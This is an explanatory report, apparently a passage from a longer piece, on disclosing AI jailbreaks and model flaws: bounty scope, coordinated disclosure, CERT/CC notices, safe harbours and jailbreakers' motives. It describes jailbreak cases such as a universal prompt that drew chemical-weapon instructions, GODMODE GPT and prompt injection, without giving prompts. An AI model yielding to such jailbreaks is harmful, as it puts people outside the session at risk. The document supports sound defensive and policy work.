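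Bounty scope rules exclude far more people than invitation requirements do. Someone who discovers by accident that a chatbot will explain how to hide self-harm from a doctor has found a serious failure, but it falls outside bounties for universal jailbreaks about weapons or flaws in agents. They can press the feedback button or write to a safety mailbox. Anthropic has asked for such reports by email since at least 2024, with enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem, but it didn't offer to pay for them. Many people who notice harmful behaviour have no technique to submit, because they used no prompting trick.

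Timing also excludes people, because a company may test its safeguards before release and close the programme before ordinary users can try the product. Anthropic partly addressed this in May 2025, when it began accepting reports of universal biological-weapons jailbreaks that people had seen on social media or public forums. People reporting a jailbreak don't need to have found it themselves, so the company can learn about techniques whose inventors would never apply to a bounty.

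Researchers in the Fable 5 programme don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement or win a contest, but they aren't paid. It's unclear whether skilled people will do this work without pay. Some clearly enjoy it, since the February 2025 challenge had been running for two days before Anthropic offered any money, but all four successful entries came after the offer.

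## How do outside researchers disclose flaws to developers?

A researcher whose discovery falls outside every bounty, or who won't sign a confidentiality agreement, can still report it privately to the developer and publish later. Security researchers have dealt with software companies this way for decades and call it coordinated disclosure. It is a compromise between publishing at once, which could let criminals use a flaw before it is fixed, and waiting until the company is ready, which would keep some flaws from ever being published.

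### How it works for software

The researcher sends a private report to the company's security staff, who acknowledge it. Both sides then agree on an embargo, a period of secrecy that often lasts 90 days, while the company writes a patch to correct the code. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes the flaw whether or not a patch is ready, which gives the company a reason to hurry. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so anyone running the software can check whether their version is affected.

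AI products fit this routine well enough when the flaw is in ordinary code. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research, describes how the security company Wiz handled GhostApproval, a flaw in six AI coding assistants. The assistants ask permission before they change files, but a malicious code project could make the request misleading and get the user to approve a change elsewhere on the computer. Amazon and the maker of Cursor each released a fix with a CVE number. Google had fixed its assistant and was waiting for a number, and two smaller companies were still working on fixes in July 2026. Anthropic disputed that the flaw was a vulnerability, although it had added a relevant warning to Claude Code nine days before Wiz's report arrived.

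Jailbreaks and other failures of the model itself fit much less well, and the trouble starts with finding someone to tell.

### Finding the right inbox

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They could not find any way to report a flaw, not even an email address for security problems, at 96 of the companies (36%). The share was 8% among companies that provide AI models and 68% among sellers of data science platforms.

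A company that welcomes security reports may not want reports of jailbreaks. Of the 264 companies surveyed, only 48 mentioned AI flaws of any kind in their policies. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted reports of them. Companies were much more willing to accept reports of threats to their own property. Ten policies mentioned model extraction, which means stealing a model by copying it, and nine of those accepted reports of it. Policies were divided on harmful answers, with ten accepting reports and twelve refusing them.

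Some companies refused because they regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Others saw no measurable effect on security or complained that such failures can't be reproduced consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

The point about the user's own session makes sense in traditional security, where the question is whether an attacker can reach somebody else's data or account. But someone who gets instructions for a weapon in their own session is a danger to people outside it. The traditional test doesn't count that harm, and it also leaves out most of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly recorded incidents they linked to these companies, while 5% of the companies accepted reports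 of such problems. (The incident database relies heavily on press reports, so it probably contains too much misinformation and too few quietly fixed security flaws.)

A policy doesn't always show what a company does. Cursor's maker has fixed some AI flaws, although its policy doesn't mention them. Eight companies, including OpenAI, exclude AI problems from their main programme but offer a separate form or address for reporting them, and pay no reward for those reports. It isn't clear which staff read them.

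Many products are built on another company's model, and a person who finds a failure in a shop's chatbot may have no way to know whose model it uses. The shop can't retrain the model, so the report is useful only if the shop forwards it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies either forward such reports or publicly name the AI services they depend on.

### Waiting for a reply

Of the policies that mention AI, 65% make some commitment about response times, compared with 31% of those that don't. These commitments range from a fixed period, such as 90 days, to a promise to answer as soon as possible.

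Barton-Cooper's attempt to report a jailbreak shows what can happen without one. In September 2025, while building tools to detect deceptive AI agents, Barton-Cooper found that a prompt written for that work was easy to turn into a universal jailbreak. It worked on three of the first four leading models tested. Barton-Cooper began contacting the affected developers that month through official channels and personal connections.

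One of them was SpaceXAI, then called xAI, whose bounty programme excludes model problems and refers people to a safety mailbox. Barton-Cooper wrote to the mailbox in October with screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. Ten months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the company had sent only an automated reply.

This is only the reporter's account. Barton-Cooper says some developers fixed the problem, while others released new models that were still vulnerable. Later versions of Grok resisted the jailbreak much better, but Barton-Cooper doesn't know whether the report contributed. A developer can act on a report without answering it, which leaves the reporter unsure whether to send more detail, look for another contact or publish.

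Contacts at developers help researchers report flaws but do not guarantee fixes. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several large developers before release and knows people at others. Yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe developers that listen but dispute how serious a flaw is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and never promise to act on a particular finding. Piao and colleagues recall an older case in which researchers reported one flaw to the makers of several commercial language systems but got little response, and most of the makers left it unfixed at the time.

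Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some silence is deliberate. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents its models' dangers may create evidence for people who later sue it for negligence. This motive is plausible, but there is no evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence. Ignoring reports would also be a poor legal strategy, because the reporter keeps a copy of the email, and an ignored warning about chemical weapons would probably look worse in court than an answered one.

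### A deadline without a patch

The best-known early case of coordinated disclosure for a language model followed the software timetable exactly. In 2023 a team mostly from Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, found that an odd kind of prompt could make ChatGPT repeat its training data word for word, including real people's contact details. The team recovered more than ten thousand passages of training data for about $200 (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*).

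Milad Nasr noticed the strange behaviour on 11 July, but the team didn't understand it until an analysis on 31 July. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on 30 August, discussed the attack with the company, and published on 28 November, after the standard 90 days. They also sent drafts to the makers of the openly available models in the study.

The flaw was less secret than these dates suggest. In early August several other people independently found the same behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, though none of them realised that the text came from the training data. Anyone who read the right posts could have used the exploit weeks before OpenAI received the report. An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it, and others can still find a failure like this by typing something odd into a chatbot.

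The team's summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, explains why a fix is harder to define for a language model. An exploit is a particular attack, and a vulnerability is the weakness that makes the attack possible. OpenAI could have stopped this exploit with a simple filter on prompts of that kind. But the filter would not have fixed the vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised its training data and could slip out of its trained behaviour. In 2025, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, by Nasr, Rando and colleagues, presented two new attacks that again recovered training data from models trained to behave well.

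By the time an embargo ends, a software company has often removed the cause of the flaw, but a language model's developer may have blocked only one way to trigger it.

The distinction between a vulnerability and its exploits helps clarify a disagreement between Google and its critics. Google has said that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google is probably right that the underlying vulnerability is slow to fix, and its critics are probably right that developers can block known exploits quickly. A report that helps a developer do so is useful even if the vulnerability remains.

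### One flaw, eight companies

A flaw in a company's code usually affects only that company, but a jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so the reporter has to tell several developers and trust all of them to keep it secret.

In early 2025, David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each told the CERT Coordination Center about a jailbreak that worked on several companies' AI services. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services for one of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google, X, Meta and Mistral. The other affected all of these except Meta's. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks low in severity on their own and was more concerned that nearly the same wording worked on so many systems.

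CERT/CC told five of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its notice on 25 April. The five companies had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date on which anyone told Microsoft.

The notice includes only DeepSeek's reply, dated 27 March. The company said the report described a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protection. It also said the model had made up the confidential settings it supposedly revealed. The jailbreak was real, but if DeepSeek is correct, no confidential settings leaked.

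CERT/CC recorded no statement from the other six companies it had notified. It reported that various vendors had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak but didn't name them, so readers in April 2025 couldn't tell from the notice which of these chatbots were still vulnerable.

DeepSeek's answer, like Anthropic's to Wiz, raises the question of who decides whether something counts as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes replacing "vulnerability" with the broader term "flaw", defined as unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. It also proposes an adjudication process to balance the interests of companies and the public, so that a company would not be the only judge of reports against it. However, the definition depends on the company having stated what its model is for, and a company could reduce the number of behaviours that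 count as flaws by keeping that statement vague.

### Telling everyone at once

Without an intermediary such as CERT/CC, the reporter has to contact each developer. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Many people will presumably report to only one company.

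Longpre and colleagues compared reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers make flaw reports public or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

Outside researchers can report flaws through FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026. The reporter answers as few as six required questions and chooses recipients from developers, security agencies and databases, and the tool suggests which ones the flaw is likely to concern. It is meant to send each recipient the same report in machine-readable form. At its release, the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Reports can also go to CERT/CC, whose experts will review them and, where they see reason to, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical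 Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

Companies can also share flaws directly with each other. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement that covers only its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they do. Without such figures, it is hard to say whether the agreement works. Longpre and colleagues found little sharing, but they may have missed some, since companies would naturally share jailbreaks in private. They also point out that companies have a reason to hold back, since they compete for the same customers.

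Confidentiality agreements can block this route too. Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants from disclosing the jailbreaks outside the programme without consent, even after the company has fixed them. It is legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 explicitly allows such warnings.

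### Publishing without a name for the flaw

Confidentiality agreements can also keep researchers from publishing. Researchers traditionally stay silent for a few months and then publish, but the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their weapons bounties can require silence indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some jailbreakers decline to sign and publish on X instead.

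When researchers publish a flaw, it generally has no official name. A CVE number works best for software that customers install, because they can compare their version with the affected ones and update. A chatbot's users don't install anything, and the developer can change the model or its filters at any time without telling them. The 2025 notice has a CERT/CC reference number but no CVE number. Carnegie Mellon University says that CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers for flaws reported through FLARE-AI, so some of those flaws may get one.

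AVID, a public database of failures in general-purpose AI, offers another kind of identifier. It distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. The distinction suits language models because one bad answer might be a fluke.

Without a shared identifier for jailbreaks, two researchers can't easily tell whether they have found the same one, and outsiders can't check whether a company has dealt with a particular jailbreak or how long it took. But adding jailbreaks to the CVE system would burden infrastructure that is already overloaded. US government auditors found that by the end of 2025 more than 27,000 CVE entries were waiting for staff at the National Vulnerability Database to add details such as severity, according to *Policy Pulse*. Jailbreaks are also easy to vary, so giving each variant its own number would quickly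 enlarge the catalogue without making it much more useful.

### Research that breaks the rules

To find a jailbreak, a researcher has to ask for something forbidden, which usually violates the terms of use. The developer may then close the researcher's account or sue. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that company policies don't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to look for threats to US national security.

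Some companies have gone beyond threats and suspended researchers' accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly suspended an artist who had helped show that the generator plagiarised existing images. Suspensions without refunds could cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The paper gives few details of the other cases, to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check them.

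Some researchers responded to the risk by choosing milder topics or telling only close colleagues what they had found. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway. It may understate the effect because it leaves out those who decided that testing a company's model wasn't worth losing access to it.

Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers for a legal safe harbour covering safety research as well as security research, and a technical one under which developers would not suspend researchers' accounts for this work. They argued that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic reserved at the time. More than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed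 an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. OpenAI extended its own to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although it remained unclear which activities this covered.

Piao and colleagues found that by 2025, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws contained some kind of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other policies. Many jailbreakers are still unsure whether they are protected, because a disclosure programme's safe harbour may not cover people who report jailbreaks if the company excludes jailbreaks from the programme.

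A company also cannot protect researchers from criminal law. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but Stanford HAI notes that research on AI safety and trustworthiness has no comparable protection. In Britain, campaigners want a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. *Policy Pulse* reported in July 2026 that this reform had stalled, and that the version under discussion would exclude bug bounty hunters. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to produce or possess in many places whatever the purpose. FLARE-AI therefore asks at the start whether a report involves such material, and if it does, refers the reporter to the authorities without accepting the material.

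The main objection to safe harbours is that attackers could pretend to be researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues answer that legal protection would depend on conduct, judged afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose that protection, and companies could still act against misuse. This is a good answer for lawsuits, since the threat of being sued for breaking the terms of use is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack.

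The objection is stronger against the technical safe harbour. Suspensions stop misuse while it is happening, and a researcher testing whether a model will explain a weapon types much the same things as someone who wants the weapon. The paper suggests two solutions. Universities, nonprofits or public bodies could vouch for researchers, give them access through the institution's accounts and take responsibility for any misuse. The paper acknowledges that this would cost money, exclude talented people without an institution and let companies choose only friendly partners. Alternatively, companies could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with independent reviewers. An appeal gives an attacker almost nothing, because the account stays closed until someone reviews the case. Appeals seem easier to defend than vouching, although a researcher may lose weeks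 of work while waiting.

### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave set out four changes that developers could make immediately.

1. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline. They could also warn governments and other affected developers.
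2. Developers would publish their criteria for a serious jailbreak in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Ideally, a researcher could appeal to an independent expert, and a company that overruled the expert would need its leaders' approval and would have to include the case in published totals.
3. Reporting programmes would run all year and cover many kinds of harm.
4. Developers would regularly exchange data on jailbreaks and ways to block them.

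Later, they would like an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work, as CERT/CC does for software. It would verify submitters' identities, grade jailbreaks to a common standard and notify all affected developers and relevant governments at the same time. After an embargo, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and report how long each model's developer took to fix the flaws.

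The first reform would probably achieve the most for the least money, since it mainly requires companies to rewrite a contract. But companies may resist the exception for governments. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic disable Fable 5 after Amazon found a jailbreak in it, and other developers presumably want to avoid a similar order.

Publishing full grading criteria is difficult for jailbreaks that involve weapons. Anthropic graded submissions to its first jailbreak bounty against lists of the key points in a dangerous answer, and publishing such a list would help people trying to build weapons. A company could publish the general standard, such as how complete an answer must be, and keep the list private, but outside experts would then need access to the list to judge an appeal.

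### Cost and the risk of leaks

Some of these reforms are easy to set up. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies with no reporting channel at least publish an email address. But somebody has to read the messages, and even that is a burden for a small company. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that machine-readable reports will be easier for large organisations to adopt than for small ones. A tool that sends one report to a dozen developers would also send a mistaken report to all of them, and each would have to work out that it was wrong.

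A clearinghouse would need specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security to grade submissions, and developers would have to fund it without controlling it. It could also further delay reports. In June 2026 the US government ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate the finding and repair of software flaws. A month later Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, warned of a clearinghouse that "functions like a committee", collecting information and then stalling when the work gets hard. Cohen was writing about ordinary software flaws, which are easier to confirm and repair than jailbreaks.

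Identity checks are another difficulty because they would discourage criminals from seeking information or flooding the clearinghouse, but would also deter researchers who fear legal trouble and some jailbreakers who prefer to work under a pseudonym. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared accept anonymous reports.

The most serious objection is that disclosure may spread the technique. At each additional company that receives a report, an employee might leak it or an intruder might steal it, and a central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports centrally, but sending them to several companies still creates several copies.

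Keeping a flaw secret also has risks, because attackers may find the same flaw, as strangers did with a ChatGPT flaw in August 2023. Disclosure can also leave out the method. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, its system card disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Customers and governments learned that the safeguards could fail, without attackers getting much they could copy.

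Openly downloadable models make it harder to time disclosure. A developer can add a filter to its own website, but it can't recall copies that other people are already running. If a jailbreak works on both hosted and downloaded models, an embargo gives developers time to protect only the hosted ones. Barton-Cooper published test results for 23 models but withheld the prompt, which remains available on request to affected developers and government institutes. Publishing the results was still a difficult decision, since attackers can also use a list of the most vulnerable models to choose where to start.

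## Why do jailbreakers publish some exploits and withhold others?

Barton-Cooper published how well a universal jailbreak worked on 23 models but kept the prompt private. Some people post their prompts on X within hours of a model's release, while others keep them for their own use or offer them for sale. Developers therefore learn of only some jailbreaks, and which ones depends partly on what the finders want.

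### Who jailbreaks and where they meet

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) describes a survey of roughly 900 chatbot users, at least a fifth of whom had tried to jailbreak a chatbot. About 13% had tried it for entertainment, 14% to explore what the system could do and 13% to get specific information, and some gave more than one reason. Men and younger people were slightly more likely to have tried. The figures cover only attempts that people were willing to admit, and some of those attempts must have failed.

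Jailbreaking often requires no technical training, because the attacker can use ordinary language, but far fewer people do it openly and often. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of these people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. They approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a professional security tester and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Twenty-four of the 28 were men, a much higher share than among the jailbreakers in the survey.

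Some of the jailbreakers were professional red teamers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems. Most jailbroke models in their spare time and spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They met on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, including in one group that admitted only professional red teamers, from any company. One interviewee thought the active group on Twitter was "at most like a dozen people".

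The group of jailbreakers has since grown, and many of them talk on Discord, a group-chat service. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across online communities and found that 42.9% of them first appeared on Discord. People there can test and improve each other's prompts in real time, under light moderation. A developer that watches only formal collections of jailbreaks will therefore see many of them only after users have refined them.

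Most of the shared prompts rarely worked, however. Attacks from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time against the models in the study, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. A developer that collected them all would have to sort through many ineffective prompts. The study also couldn't cover private groups, where people may share prompts they don't want a developer to see.

Criminals also look for jailbreaks on hidden forums and the messaging app Telegram. They want help with malware, phishing and other fraud, and some say they sell prompts to each other.

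### Why people publish

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly jailbroke models out of curiosity and for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Several played games such as getting a model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead, and one challenged friends and family to join in. Such results are more rewarding with an audience. Many interviewees mentioned the credit they got for adding something to the discussion, and one had a ChatGPT post that 100,000 people saw. Another hoped for a job offer.

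The group's norms encouraged sharing. Interviewees took care to credit other people's ideas, and one was anxious to explain that most of the examples in a popular blog post came from others. Only one person could remember any criticism for publishing jailbreaks, and that happened once.

Some published exploits to show that the models could be broken. One interviewee didn't want anyone, including the head of OpenAI, to believe that the company had its models under control, and wanted people to see that a clever opponent could break them at once. A private report can't do this, because the company decides whether anyone hears about it. A published prompt is much harder to dismiss because anyone can try it.

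Publication can also warn people a private report would not reach. Another interviewee was worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks a product built on a language model. Nobody had a fix, so developers needed to know which products not to build. There were far too many developers to notify individually, and a report to OpenAI would not have reached them. This is the best argument for publishing in the interviews, though it applies better to a whole type of weakness than to a single prompt.

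Publishing also put pressure on developers, and it seems to have worked. Interviewees saw companies block methods from week to week. Many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models by the time the study appeared, and the researchers thought the jailbreakers' openness was part of the reason. Developers badly needed testers at the time, and their staff used the best-known jailbreakers' accounts as a free resource. Large companies now have their own testers, so they probably depend less on these accounts than they did in 2023.

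Security firms have a commercial reason to publish. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI* that in 2025 the AI security company HiddenLayer described a technique that it said got past the safeguards of every major model, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Publicity is probably worth more than secrecy to a firm whose customers want protection from such attacks.

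Finally, some people publish because they have nobody to sell to. Most bounties exclude ordinary jailbreaks or admit only invited participants, so someone who finds a jailbreak may as well take the credit. It's hard to say how many would keep quiet if paid, because the interviewees of 2022 and 2023 mostly had no bounty to apply to. Few of them were jailbreaking for money anyway.

These motives favour jailbreaks that make good posts. Several interviewees doubted that the outputs attracting the most attention, such as offensive language, were the most harmful. One said "who cares, right?" about a chatbot that had been tricked into being rude in a private conversation. Published jailbreaks are also often badly documented. Most interviewees had no system for recording their prompts or the answers, and much of what the community knew was in screenshots scattered around the internet.

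### Pliny the Liberator

The most famous jailbreaker goes by Pliny the Liberator. In VentureBeat's 2024 article *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, Pliny insisted on anonymity, said they had started jailbreaking only about nine months earlier, and credited their success to creativity, watching for patterns and practice.

That year Pliny used OpenAI's tool for building custom chatbots to release "GODMODE GPT", a version of GPT-4o that would swear and give instructions for making napalm. It was on the ChatGPT website and spread on Twitter until a news site wrote about it. OpenAI removed it within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker*. But OpenAI only had to delete one chatbot, and the removal doesn't show that it dealt with the technique behind it.

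In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a family of models that anyone could download, and opened a $500,000 challenge for researchers who found new risks in them. Pliny could, at least in principle, have entered a jailbreak in the challenge, but announced it on X instead. That probably affected Pliny's eligibility, according to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025). Withholding the prompt would have had little value anyway, since a published prompt would keep working on the downloaded copies.

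Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Shortly afterwards, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's supposed system prompt. Anthropic did not yet have its open programme on HackerOne, but it accepted reports by email.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said a true jailbreak must get past its classifiers and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which is possible with nearly every language model, and that the answers that did come from Fable 5 contained only general, public information. Anthropic also said it had reviewed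 recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get really dangerous content.

The two sides partly disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak. If Pliny got Fable 5 to answer questions it would normally refuse, most people would call that a jailbreak, even if it was narrow and the classifiers never failed. Anthropic's standard is much higher, and its case looks stronger by that standard because it could compare the screenshots with its own records. But nobody outside the company can check its review, and the screenshots are not enough to prove either side right.

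On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew it for all users. It came back on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Hall blames Pliny's viral post for drawing the government's attention, although the order came after Amazon had also found a jailbreak. Whichever mattered more, other jailbreakers could now see that a bypass might lead to every customer losing access to a model.

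In July Pliny, who had been publishing exploits for years, announced another technique that supposedly worked on all the leading models, but withheld it, citing fear of "more model bans". Pliny's name and talk of "liberated" models suggest a belief that people should have AI without restrictions, which could explain both publishing the earlier exploits and withholding this one. Publishing a jailbreak gives people an unrestricted model for a while, but they lose the model entirely if the government responds by taking it away.

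Pliny gave outsiders no way to test the claim. No developer appears to have said publicly that it received the technique, so the companies may still not know what it is. Other techniques, including HiddenLayer's and Barton-Cooper's, have worked on several companies' models. But *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* shows that Barton-Cooper's prompt, which worked almost every time on some older models, failed completely on Anthropic's newer ones. So a single technique that beat every leading model in July 2026 would have been a considerable achievement.

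Announcing a secret technique also brings some of the fame of publishing it, without the risk that somebody will find it doesn't work. Pliny's claim is more credible than a stranger's would be because of Pliny's record, but it remains unproven.

### Why people withhold

Much less is known about people who keep jailbreaks to themselves. Inie and colleagues studied people who shared jailbreaks openly, and acknowledged that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. The evidence on why people withhold jailbreaks comes mostly from a few who have explained their reasons and from sellers' advertisements.

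The simplest reason to withhold a prompt is that developers soon block published ones. The interviewees knew this and published anyway, since many of them cared more about the fun of finding the next trick than about having a method that would last. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get work done, such as a novelist who wants violent scenes or a security engineer whose legitimate questions keep setting off a classifier, would lose a useful tool by posting it. The 13% of survey participants who were after specific information may include many such people, though the survey doesn't show whether they found a lasting method or hid it. If they did both, developers are missing prompts that people use regularly, including some that would show where their safeguards refuse too much.

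Most people in this position probably never make a decision about secrecy. They got the answer they wanted and closed the window.

Others keep prompts to sell them. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, covers criminal forums and Telegram around the release of Fable 5. One forum user said that Telegram channels and bots were selling low-cost jailbreak prompts. On 8 June another person claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but gave no prices. ZeroFox found no Fable 5 jailbreaks for sale on Telegram.

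This is evidence that a market exists, but not strong evidence that the prompts are any good. Sellers have good reason to lie, and ZeroFox, which sells protection against the threats it describes, doesn't report testing any of the prompts. If the prompts are cheap, many of them may be old, copied from public posts or likely to stop working soon. It would be odd to sell a universal jailbreak for a low price when it could win a bounty of tens of thousands of dollars, unless the seller couldn't get into the bounty program or didn't want to give a name. The prompts that sellers keep private probably concern cybercrime more than anything else, since that is what these buyers want.

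Criminals sometimes publish their methods too. On 10 June a Russian-speaking member of one forum claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on information security and gave away the complete method with an explanation. This person apparently also wanted recognition, but from a different audience. The post may have reached thousands of potential attackers without reaching Anthropic, unless a company like ZeroFox was monitoring the forum.

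Bounty terms also keep finds secret. 0DIN (2026) lists a jailbreak of three Claude models, which it rated low in severity, with a disclosure date of 19 August 2025 and a publication date of 11 August 2026. Even minor finds can therefore take almost a year to become public. These terms hide jailbreaks from the public, and possibly from other developers, but not from the company that pays for the report.

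Finders who fear causing harm may also keep a jailbreak from the public and report it privately if they have somebody to tell. Barton-Cooper's prompt drew dangerous answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as cyberattacks, and it needed no adjustment for each model. Barton-Cooper published only a limited description, worried that even a general one might help somebody rebuild the prompt. This kind of caution keeps the most dangerous jailbreaks out of public view, but whether they reach the developer depends on whether it has a working inbox for reports.

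Others withhold exploits because they fear losing their accounts, like the researchers who told only close colleagues about their finds. A pseudonym like Pliny's reduces this risk, but university and company employees who must publish under their real names have more to lose. This fear is therefore likely to keep careful professional work unpublished on the most sensitive subjects, where the prompts look most like a criminal's.

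Fear of a government's reaction is a new motive for withholding exploits, and the evidence for it is essentially Pliny's own statement. But other jailbreakers could easily adopt the same reasoning. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to share findings about jailbreaks rapidly as part of its deal with Washington, according to the Miami Herald. A jailbreaker who fears another ban might therefore be unwilling to tell even the developer in private, since the report could reach the officials who ordered the last ban. Most other motives still allow some form of private reporting. This one may prevent it for the techniques that officials would take most seriously, those that work on several models or help with cyberattacks.

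### Do developers see only the least valuable exploits?

If people keep the jailbreaks they can use or sell and post the rest, developers will see the ones worth least to their finders. The effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jailbreakers find 90 narrow techniques and 10 universal ones, and publish 72 of the narrow ones but only 2 of the universal ones. Universal techniques would then make up 10% of those found but less than 3% of those published. A company that judged its safeguards by public posts would think them much stronger than they are.

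PrompTrend's low success rates fit this explanation, because people who kept their best prompts would leave mostly bad ones in public. The rates could also be low because developers had read the posts and blocked what worked, or because most people who post jailbreaks aren't very good at it, and the figures can't show which explanation is right.

There are also clear counterexamples. HiddenLayer published a technique that, if its account is right, was about as powerful as a jailbreak could be. Before July 2026, Pliny regularly gave exploits away as soon as a new model came out. People who want fame or customers have more reason to publish a jailbreak the more impressive it is. The claim is more accurate for finders who need a jailbreak to keep working, such as regular users and criminals running a scheme.

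Some of the most valuable techniques also reach developers without becoming public. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute leads a team that looks for universal jailbreaks and has spent two years working with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team's success rate against leading models is 100%, although developers' improvements have made the work much harder. Government testers earn a salary for finding jailbreaks and gain nothing by withholding them from developers. If testers like these reported another five of the ten universal techniques in the example, the developer would know about seven, while the public would still know about two.

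So the bias is worst for outsiders, who see mainly public posts, and for developers that have no private testers or don't answer emailed reports. A company with good private channels sees much more, but it still can't count the jailbreaks that criminals and satisfied users keep to themselves.

Other people may find a withheld technique on their own, as happened with the ChatGPT flaw of 2023. Barton-Cooper needed only two or three hours to get the jailbreak working reliably on one model, using methods that others had already documented separately. Pliny, working independently, later published a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that used similar techniques. Any developer that had acted on Barton-Cooper's private report would have had a head start in defending against it.

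## How did one jailbreak report take Claude Fable 5 offline?

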